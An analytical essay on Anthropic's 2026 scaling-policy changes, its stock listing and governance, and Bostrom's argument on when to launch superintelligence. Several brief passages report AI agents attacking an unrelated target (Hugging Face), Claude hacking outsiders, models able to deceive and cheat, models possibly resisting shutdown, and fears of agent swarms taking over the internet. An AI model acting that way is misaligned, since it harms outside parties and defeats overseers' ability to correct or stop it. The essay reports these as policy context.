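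Anthropic acknowledged several problems when it announced the change. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but in practice it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show from those tests that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and the highest level of safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. For instance, protecting a model against the most capable state hackers would probably require help from national security agencies.

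Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by setting future requirements so low that any model would meet them. To its credit, it rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. But the old policy required a pause precisely when Anthropic could not provide the necessary safeguards. Because those safeguards may be impossible, the pause could be long, but that is a reason to drop the promise only if pausing unilaterally does more harm than good.

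The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its work in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation the better-developer argument is about. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

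*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anyone who thought the company had bound itself permanently was mistaken. If so, the old promise was weaker than it looked, and recruits who chose Anthropic because of it were rewarding the company for a stronger commitment than it had made.

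Ten months earlier, OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its requirements in response to a careless competitor. On this point Anthropic, the leader in safety, moved towards its rival, although rivals were supposed to imitate Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the same forum, claims that Anthropic's positions consistently shift in OpenAI's direction and that Anthropic has lobbied to weaken regulation. One revision is not enough to establish such a pattern, and Anthropic's reasons do not depend on OpenAI's example.

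### From pausing to pacing

In the June 2026 post that Olson quotes, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to slowing down, warning that the least cautious developers might catch up. Three months later its chief executive decided that the field had to slow down anyway.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

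Amodei still thought that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. In his view, studying the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out what governments could have done with three more years, even though Anthropic itself had complained in February that governments were moving too slowly.

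His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, then common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, then an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. It went further in November, when, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It also barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for its first 14 days, except in safety work.

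Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days of such waiting. He is asking much more of everyone than Anthropic does alone, which fits the company's argument about careless rivals but also shows how little a single company can do under that argument. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, has the opposite complaint, that such rules would let the leading companies shut out newcomers and that nobody would be watching the regulator.

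The delay is also a small test of the June argument. If it doesn't let a less careful developer overtake Anthropic, then a careful developer can slow down alone by at least six weeks without the harm the company feared.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that looked to him like racing. Mowshowitz gives the list and Amodei's answer.

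Calvin first pointed to Anthropic's growth. The company had set up a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks. Amodei replied that all this was ordinary business and dated from before his call to pace the frontier. The timing is a fair answer to a charge of hypocrisy. But racing is ordinary business for a frontier developer, and using Claude to develop AI is an early form of the recursive self-improvement that he now wants to limit by law.

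Calvin also objected to the company's own rules. He cited the withdrawn promise to pause and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which he described as weaker and lacking any binding provisions on internal use of models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

The rest of the list concerned Anthropic's dealings with Washington:

- It told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. It later retreated from this.
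- After the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated outside evaluators across the industry, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
- It gave congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled these three matters better, and took responsibility for them. The company had already promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft only translated older proposals into legal language, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable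 and Troubling*). By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

The most revealing item is the remark about second place, which Mowshowitz's version of the list attributes to Anthropic without naming a speaker. It is close to the position that Amodei denies holding, because a company that can work on safety only from first place has to win. Amodei contradicts the remark in a footnote to his November essay, where he writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading.

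Amodei answered with nine of his decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence. Besides Mythos, the biological filters and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, they included support for California's AI safety law SB 53 and a public clash with the Pentagon in February 2026. He had also argued in June that the government should be able to block a model's release, which drew intense attacks. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt the company, but thinks other considerations partly forced some of them on it.

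The two lists are evidence on different questions, so neither cancels the other. Amodei shows that Anthropic will give up revenue, political favour and part of its lead for safety. Calvin asks whether it would give up its place at the frontier, and none of the nine decisions required that.

### What would count against the strategy

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds no explanation of why he believes it can be, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. A similar objection applies to the race to the top, which cannot be tested because its reasoning recommends leading whatever happens. If rivals copy Anthropic's practices, the strategy is working; if they do not, Anthropic needs a bigger lead to influence them; and if AI becomes more dangerous, it matters even more that a careful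 company is in front.

The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as though alignment might be unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. Amodei's later promise to stop applies only once he is convinced that safety is impossible. If test results are ambiguous, as the company found with its biology tests, Anthropic should be cautious under the earlier rule but can continue its work under the later one.

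Dubach suggests judging the strategy by whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities. So far the results are mixed. The first scaling policies spread within months, but a Chinese developer also came close to Mythos's hacking abilities within about eight months, and rivals have been slow to adopt the most burdensome precautions. If Anthropic is still the only developer with its new kind of waiting period a year from now, except where the law requires one, that would be evidence that its example has little influence when restraint is burdensome. It would be a worse sign if rivals were more willing to follow Anthropic in dropping the promise to pause than they had been to follow it in making one.

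The pauses of 2026 fit poorly with the claim that the leading developer raises everyone's standards. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, about three months before Anthropic postponed its own. OpenAI's pause followed its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, so an accident probably did more to slow it than any rival's example. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said that no safety or security incident triggered Anthropic's delay, although in September he had cited the attack as a reason for slowing the whole field. If another company's example played any part in Anthropic's delay, Anthropic was following that company.

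Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic. But the company could state in advance which practices it expects rivals to adopt, by what date, and what it would do if they did not. Since Amodei accepts that the strategy works to some extent even when Anthropic isn't in the lead, the company would not have to close if rivals failed to adopt those practices. It could let another company lead while it continued to publish its own safety research.

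## Anthropic's stock market listing: duties to investors, staff and the public

Anthropic's strategy requires money as well as a lead over other developers, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to elDiarioAR's *Los “millonarios de papel” de la IA*. Anthropic claims to act for humanity, but it now also owes something to its shareholders, who include many of its staff. Investors, staff and the public will sometimes want different things, especially when safety is expensive.

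### What a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Section 365 of the state's corporation law requires its directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

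The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. It protects any informed decision that is free of conflicts of interest and that a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety more freely than those of an ordinary company, but the law will rarely require them to.

Only stockholders can sue to enforce this balance. In a listed company, those suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Since 2% of Anthropic is worth about $30 billion, the effective threshold is $2 million. Under the law, directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Members of the public who own no stock therefore cannot sue to enforce the balance if Anthropic neglects humanity, the stated beneficiary of its work.

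The rule limits who can sue because otherwise the directors would face claims both from people who wanted more AI sooner and from people who wanted none. A charity worried about AI could buy $2 million of shares and sue as a stockholder, and so could an investor who thought Anthropic too cautious. In either case, a court would defer to any reasonable decision by the board.

### Customers, staff and bystanders

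Delaware's rule is a compromise between two theories of what managers owe. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners and should make as much money for them as law and ethical custom allow. He thought an executive who spends profits on good causes is in effect taxing the owners without their consent. The philosopher R. Edward Freeman argued in *Strategic Management* (1984) that managers must attend to all stakeholders, meaning anyone who can affect, or is affected by, the company's pursuit of its goals.

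Friedman's view works badly when a company can do more damage than it could pay for, because shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. Suppose that releasing a model would earn Anthropic $20 billion but carried a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, which would bankrupt the company. If the shares are worth $1.5 trillion, the shareholders' expected loss is $15 billion, so they would still expect to gain from the release. The expected harm to everyone is $500 billion, 25 times what the release would earn. Extinction affects investors' calculations even less. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the company's registration filing, Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone.

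Freeman's theory counts everyone whom such damage would reach as a stakeholder, but it groups them with customers and staff, who have made a deal with Anthropic and can bargain or leave. A farmer who has never used Claude has agreed to nothing and cannot avoid the damage. A company can reasonably trade a customer's wish for lower prices against an employee's wish for higher pay, but trading the farmer's life against either is much harder to justify.

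Kenneth Goodpaster, in *Business Ethics and Stakeholder Analysis* (1991), offers a better account of the farmer's claim. He argues that managers have special duties to shareholders and ordinary moral duties to everyone else, and that shareholders cannot authorise managers to do what the shareholders themselves would have no right to do. On this view, the farmer has the same claim as anyone else not to be put in grave danger, whether or not he is a stakeholder, and the directors' duty to investors does not weaken that claim.

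Some risks must be acceptable without the consent of everyone exposed to them, or nobody could fly a plane over a house. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Air travel roughly passes this test, because the danger to people on the ground is tiny, public authorities set the safety rules and most people gain something. AI development would come closer to passing if the people it endangers shared in the gains and had a say in its limits.

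Investors are better off than the farmer because securities law requires the company to warn them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. Anyone who bought shares after reading this accepted the risk to their money and can sell. The farmer faces the same danger to his life, but no one was required to get his consent.

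### Who controls the company

Anthropic's main safeguard for its purpose is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve a goal rather than to enrich particular beneficiaries. The trustees could at first choose one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions by the board. According to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026.

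The Trust can elect and remove those directors, but it does not set strategy. The four trustees at the time of the filing were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good governance but not to AI safety. Trustees don't need to know how to train models to recognise a reckless board, but those who cannot judge technical evidence themselves depend on the company to explain it.

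The seven co-founders hold most of the votes on almost everything except the Trust's choice of directors. A company they own holds a single share with 50.1% of those votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A majority of the seven decides how to use it. Without a majority, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the seven together have about 61%.

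This arrangement was a late addition. The first draft of the filing had no founders' share and left control with the Trust, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter. The share has no fixed end date, but Libnanews reports from the final prospectus that if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days, the company takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days.

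The Trust's security is harder to judge. AI Lab Watch had complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it under terms Anthropic had not published. Fortune (June 2026) described a Harvard paper in which Fried and Reiter found that a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust.

After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the Trust if employees joined them. Employees have special votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The Trust can therefore check the founders only while enough employees would side with it. At OpenAI, employees sided with their chief executive against the board.

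Public shareholders have very little power. Anthropic told them that they generally "will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) says they could do nothing if the managers proved not up to the job. That is a slight exaggeration, since they can sell their shares, sue, or decide a vote on which the founders are deadlocked.

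### The pressure of fixed costs

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of the year's net losses arose because the notes it had sold to investors gained value as the company did, and an accounting rule required it to record that increase as a loss.

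Anthropic's future bills are a more serious matter. The company has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, with about $70 billion due within a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, not quite enough to cover that year's payments, let alone salaries. Spread evenly over the following nine years, the remaining $825 billion would come to about $92 billion a year.

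Anthropic cannot cancel many of these contracts, even if it doesn't use the computers. But many of its customers can stop paying whenever they like, and the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic therefore needs to keep selling better models, whatever its shareholders think.

The share structure protects the founders from being outvoted by investors, but Anthropic must still pay its suppliers, and a court will enforce those bills. Anthropic also told investors, in Mowshowitz's summary, that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, and that most of its proposals for slowing down would work only if the whole industry adopted them. Its postponement of a training run in November suggests that it might still slow down alone, despite what it said in the filing.

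### A six-month delay

Suppose Anthropic's directors want to hold back a new model for six months because they think it is unsafe. The table shows who could stop them, and who could force a delay if the directors did not want one.

| Party | To stop the delay | To force a delay |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | Replace the directors it chose | Replace the directors it chose |
| The founders | Press the board as executives, or overrule the Trust with employees' votes | Hold the model back as executives |
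| Staff | Threaten to leave | Refuse to work on the release |
| Public shareholders | Sell, or sue with little hope | Sell, or sue with little hope |
| The general public | Nothing | Persuade a government to act |

A lawsuit against the delay would almost certainly fail, because the directors would have made an informed decision for a purpose in the charter. Anthropic had also warned investors in its filing that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. Courts would defer in the same way to a board that released the model too soon, provided that it had considered the risks.

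The Trust could not order a release or a delay, and it could not dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to replace directors until it had a board willing to act. That might take too long to prevent a release planned for the following week.

On a harsh estimate of the cost to Anthropic, its revenue would stop growing for the whole six months. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, and two more quarters of growth at that rate would bring in about $61 billion. With no growth, Anthropic would take in $34 billion, which is $27 billion less. It would owe suppliers roughly $35 billion over the same period, but it had more than $130 billion in hand even before the listing, so it could afford to wait.

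The owners might lose more. If the delay reduced the share price by 10%, they would lose $150 billion on paper. The founders own about a tenth of the company, so $15 billion of that loss would be theirs. But they have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they keep those pledges, charities would bear $12 billion of the founders' loss and the founders would bear $3 billion.

Employees would lose much more than that. They held share options worth about $119 billion at the end of September, so a 10% fall would cost them at least $12 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell no more than 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. An early delay would therefore reduce the value of their remaining holdings before they could sell them. A founder who wanted to defeat a cautious Trust would need these employees' votes.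 But the employees with the most votes have promised the most to charity, and may care less about the share price.

People outside the company would gain any safety that came from delaying the model's release, but anyone waiting for a medicine it might help discover would wait longer. If the board released the model and it caused a catastrophe, shareholders would lose their investment and everyone else would bear the rest of the harm.

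### Promises to share the gains

Besides the founders' pledges, Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the pledges are worth about $120 billion and the fund about $75 billion. Together they make up 13% of Anthropic, about half the share of OpenAI that the OpenAI foundation owns after the restructuring. Divided equally among everyone alive, they would come to about $24 each, far less than schemes for sharing AI's gains worldwide aim to distribute.

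The fund already has its shares, but the founders still own most of what they have pledged. The public cannot make the founders keep their pledges, and the founders can choose which causes to support. Amodei has put some shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts in which the donor recommends the grants. He cannot take those shares back, but he still votes about 4.6 million of them.

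Anthropic's founders have promised almost exactly as much to charity as the roughly $121 billion the company has committed to pay Google, one of its suppliers. Google can go to court if Anthropic doesn't pay, but no future recipient of the donations can sue the founders for them. This is no reason to think the founders are insincere, and giving away four-fifths of their fortunes would be extraordinarily generous, but the public has only their word until they do it.

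Even a perfectly kept pledge would meet only part of Hansson's test, because it could give the farmer some share in the gains but no say in the risk. Public officials gained some say over OpenAI's restructuring because it began as a charity. They had no such opportunity with Anthropic, which began as a business. Fried and Reiter nevertheless consider Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, although they wrote before reports of the founders' share.

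### Founders whom investors cannot outvote

Anthropic argues that this structure lets the founders do what is right even when investors would punish them for it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warning that their decisions may conflict with investors' financial interests. Impatient shareholders might have prevented decisions such as the delay of Mythos. Spreading control over seven people is also safer than giving it to one.

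But founders who are protected from investors may still be driven by ambition. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies, in which insiders keep most of the votes, have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years of trading, so protected founders evidently have not usually sacrificed returns. Google's founders kept control when it listed in 2004, and within seven years the Federal Trade Commission had accused the company of deceiving users about their privacy.

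Activist shareholders at Meta tried for years to raise child safety at annual meetings, but the company, whose founder controls the vote, resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve these concerns. At Anthropic, too, a shareholder proposal for stronger safeguards could pass only if the founders agreed or were deadlocked.

The founders' control therefore makes the outcome depend more on their judgement. If the founders are as careful as they believe, their control makes Anthropic's advantage over its rivals more likely to last, but if they aren't, it leaves fewer people able to correct them. Their description of themselves is weak evidence of how careful they are, since most people overrate their own morality.

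That leaves the Trust as the main formal check. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement of an independent nominating committee, and that the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The Trust is a safeguard against the founders, but its power has thus given one of them a larger part in choosing directors. It is unclear what would happen if the trustees tried to overrule the founders on safety. Anthropic could make this clearer by publishing the exact votes needed to override the Trust, and by guaranteeing the trustees their own technical advisers and the right to explain a disagreement in public.

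## Bostrom's calculation: what is owed to people now alive, and who would share the gains

Most people endangered by AI own no shares in the companies that build it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that they could still gain, because superintelligence might lengthen their lives so much that even a very dangerous launch would improve their prospects. If he is right, a developer that holds back bears some responsibility for the people who die waiting.

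Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, for whom surgery is dangerous but refusing it is fatal. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing. The paper considers only the interests of people now alive, leaving future generations for later work, and does not examine which countries or companies would profit most.

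### Forty years against 1,400

In the simplest version, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone, L₀ the average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, and L₁ the life expectancy after a successful launch. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x)L₁ > L₀.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, because the median person is a little over 30 and life expectancy at birth is about 73. He sets L₁ at 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy if x, the chance that everyone dies, is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Even if x is 90%, life expectancy is 140 years.

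The result depends on superintelligence defeating ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also assumes that the 1,000th year of a life is worth as much as the coming year, which few people believe. Bostrom points out that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

### Waiting for a safer launch

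More time may let researchers make superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying in any year before the launch. Suppose the risk from launching is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses 2 points. The two nearly cancel, so the best wait is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, waiting a year lowers it by 5 points and the loss from deaths is only 1.25 points, so it is best to wait 9.4 years, until the risk is about 19%.

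Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in several ways. The table shows how long it is best to wait when research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except that discounting replaces the first row's equal weighting.

| Assumption | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
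| People discount future years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it makes distant centuries of life count for less, while a better life after the launch favours hurrying. Even with all these adjustments, the calculation would have humanity launch with an 18% to 21% chance of killing everyone.

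Giving priority to the worse off shortens the wait further. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many can't wait for a safer one. Bostrom considers the opposite view, that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and the young should come first, which would lengthen the wait considerably. He thinks this view rests on confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

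The model probably overstates the harm of short waits. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the 2.5% Bostrom assumes. With forty years of life remaining, most people will die decades from now, but the model spreads their deaths evenly from the start. A death rate between 0.76% and 1%, which allows for people growing older, lengthens the best wait in the top left cell of the table from eight months to about 9 to 11 years.

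### Why move fast and then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. For the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year. The rate is 25% for the following year and then drops back to 5%. Those 3.6 months remove about 30% of the risk, as much as seven years of research at the pre-AGI rate. If the risk starts at 20%, the ideal plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to skip the five-year wait, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching.

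Bostrom chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical study of when to pause, finds that a later pause can make safety research more productive, because models are stronger by then, and leaves the knowledge gained less time to go out of date. But it also leaves people unprotected against dangers that arise before the pause. In Bostrom's main models, all the danger from superintelligence comes at launch, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that a system can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

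### Objections to the calculation

In a footnote, Bostrom allows x to stand for the share of humanity that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. A reader discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that, under the simple model, it would then be worth killing 97% of people at random so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The reader added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer this to a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

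In the discussion, Bostrom denies that the simple model shows a 97% risk to be acceptable, because it covers only the effect on life expectancy and leaves out fairness and people's aversion to risk. He also thinks that killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. But a developer that launches a superintelligence does more than allow progress, because it takes the step that may kill people. The refined models reduce the problem but don't remove it, since a launch at a 19% risk has the same effect on life expectancy as killing about 1.6 billion people at random.

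Consent is a separate problem, because a heart patient chooses surgery for himself and only he dies if it fails. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his views about AI, complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a doctor can work out the odds of an operation without claiming the right to order it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that the calculation gives nobody permission to launch. Even if 60% voted in favour, a launch would expose more than 3 billion people to a risk they had not accepted.

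Bostrom's omission of future generations surprised many readers, because he had helped make the interests of those generations central to the study of extinction. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003) he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. He told his critics that he does not endorse the narrower view as the whole truth, but thinks it may deserve some weight among others. Some readers defended the narrower view by arguing that people show little concern for distant descendants in how they save and vote. But people can care less about their descendants than about themselves without being indifferent to extinction.

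Giving even a little weight to later generations makes the best launch date much later. One reader reworked the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years to launch instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect to live for 1,008 years. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to accept more risk.

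People now alive might also live much longer without superintelligence. If there is a 20% chance that ordinary medicine will defeat ageing in time for them, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 312 years instead of 40, and the limit in the simple model falls from 97% to 78%. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a longer wait, and models what would happen if death rates fell sharply. He does not estimate how likely this is, but notes that progress against ageing has been slow. Readers also suggested cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks current methods might already preserve people well enough, but very few people have signed up.

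### Whether delay wrongs people

Bostrom made the case against delay in a story, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, about a dragon that ate thousands of people every day. Anyone who could have stopped the dragon sooner and did nothing would have deserved serious blame. If people now alive have a claim to be rescued from ageing, a developer may seem to owe it to them to move quickly.

In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of faster development compared a compulsory pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. An opponent answered that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure has not harmed the patients who needed it. A developer that pauses its own work is more like the scientist, while a government that stops a willing developer is more like the gunman. So even if a ban could wrong the dying, a developer does not necessarily wrong them by holding back.

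The comparison with the gunman also assumes that the operation endangers only the patient. If it could kill everyone in the city, people would be entitled to stop it until the surgeon had made it safer, however badly the patient needed it. The dying do have a weaker claim, that nobody should make them wait without a good reason. A developer would violate that claim by withholding a safe treatment to keep its price high, but not by delaying a launch while each month made it substantially safer.

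Bostrom's calculation does not show that a particular developer should race. He asks when humanity should launch, as if it could choose the date. He acknowledges that nobody has such control and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. The benefit he describes comes from a successful launch, whoever carries it out, so it gives a developer no reason to want to win the race.

Launching earlier has some value, which the break-even condition leaves out. At a 20% risk, launching a year sooner is worth about 2 percentage points of risk in Bostrom's model, and about 0.6 points at the actual death rate. If research would have removed 2 points of risk in that year, launching sooner gains nothing in the first case and does harm in the second, even before counting the other dangers of a race.

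Racing could also eliminate the pause that makes Bostrom's plan attractive. He rather likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up and does not need a large enforcement system. But he estimates that present leads are a few months, much less than the 1.3 years in the scenario above. If every developer moves fast because the others do, none of them may be able to pause. Haggstrom fears that Amodei will still find the paper encouraging.

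### When only some people gain access

The figure of 97% assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets 1,400 years. Suppose instead that each person has a chance a of gaining access to the treatment, and otherwise keeps a life expectancy of 40 years. Launching raises a person's life expectancy if

(1 − x)[1,400a + 40(1 − a)] > 40.

If a tenth of people gain access, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years and the acceptable risk falls to 77%. If only one person in a hundred gains access, the acceptable risk falls to 25%. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would benefit. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, and the acceptable risk would be roughly 1 in 80,000.

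These averages apply only to people who do not know whether they will get the treatment. If the risk is 50% and a tenth of people get access, average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 88. But that tenth can expect 700 years, while everyone else's expectation falls to 20. Someone who knows they will never get the treatment should refuse any risk, unless superintelligence would help them in some other way. Giving priority to the worse off then favours waiting, because poor people are the most likely to miss out. Some readers feared a worse outcome than missing out, in which a superintelligence loyal to a few owners would leave everyone else in permanent servitude.

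Part of this objection has a good answer. New medicines usually reach more people as they become cheaper, and waiting for a treatment is much better than never getting it. Someone who gets access 20 years after the launch has a life expectancy of about 865 years if the launch succeeds, so the acceptable risk for that person is still 95%. So the objection matters most if people are excluded for life. Effective combinations of HIV drugs were available in rich countries from 1996, but most patients in Africa had to wait until the following decade or later, and many died before getting them. The drugs eventually spread, with a great deal of public money and political pressure. A company or government in sole control of a superintelligence might be able to ignore such pressure.

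### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed one way to spread the gains. It was published by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom then directed. Under the proposal, an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. Signing early should be easy, because the company would gain goodwill immediately and would probably never have to pay.

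The payment depends on a company's profits as a share of the world's annual output. Under one schedule in the proposal, a company gives nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company would pay nothing until its profits passed $120 billion a year. If it made a profit of $2.4 trillion, it would give away about $251 billion, or $31 for each person alive. If it made $24 trillion, a fifth of world output, it would give away about $8.2 trillion, or $1,000 each.

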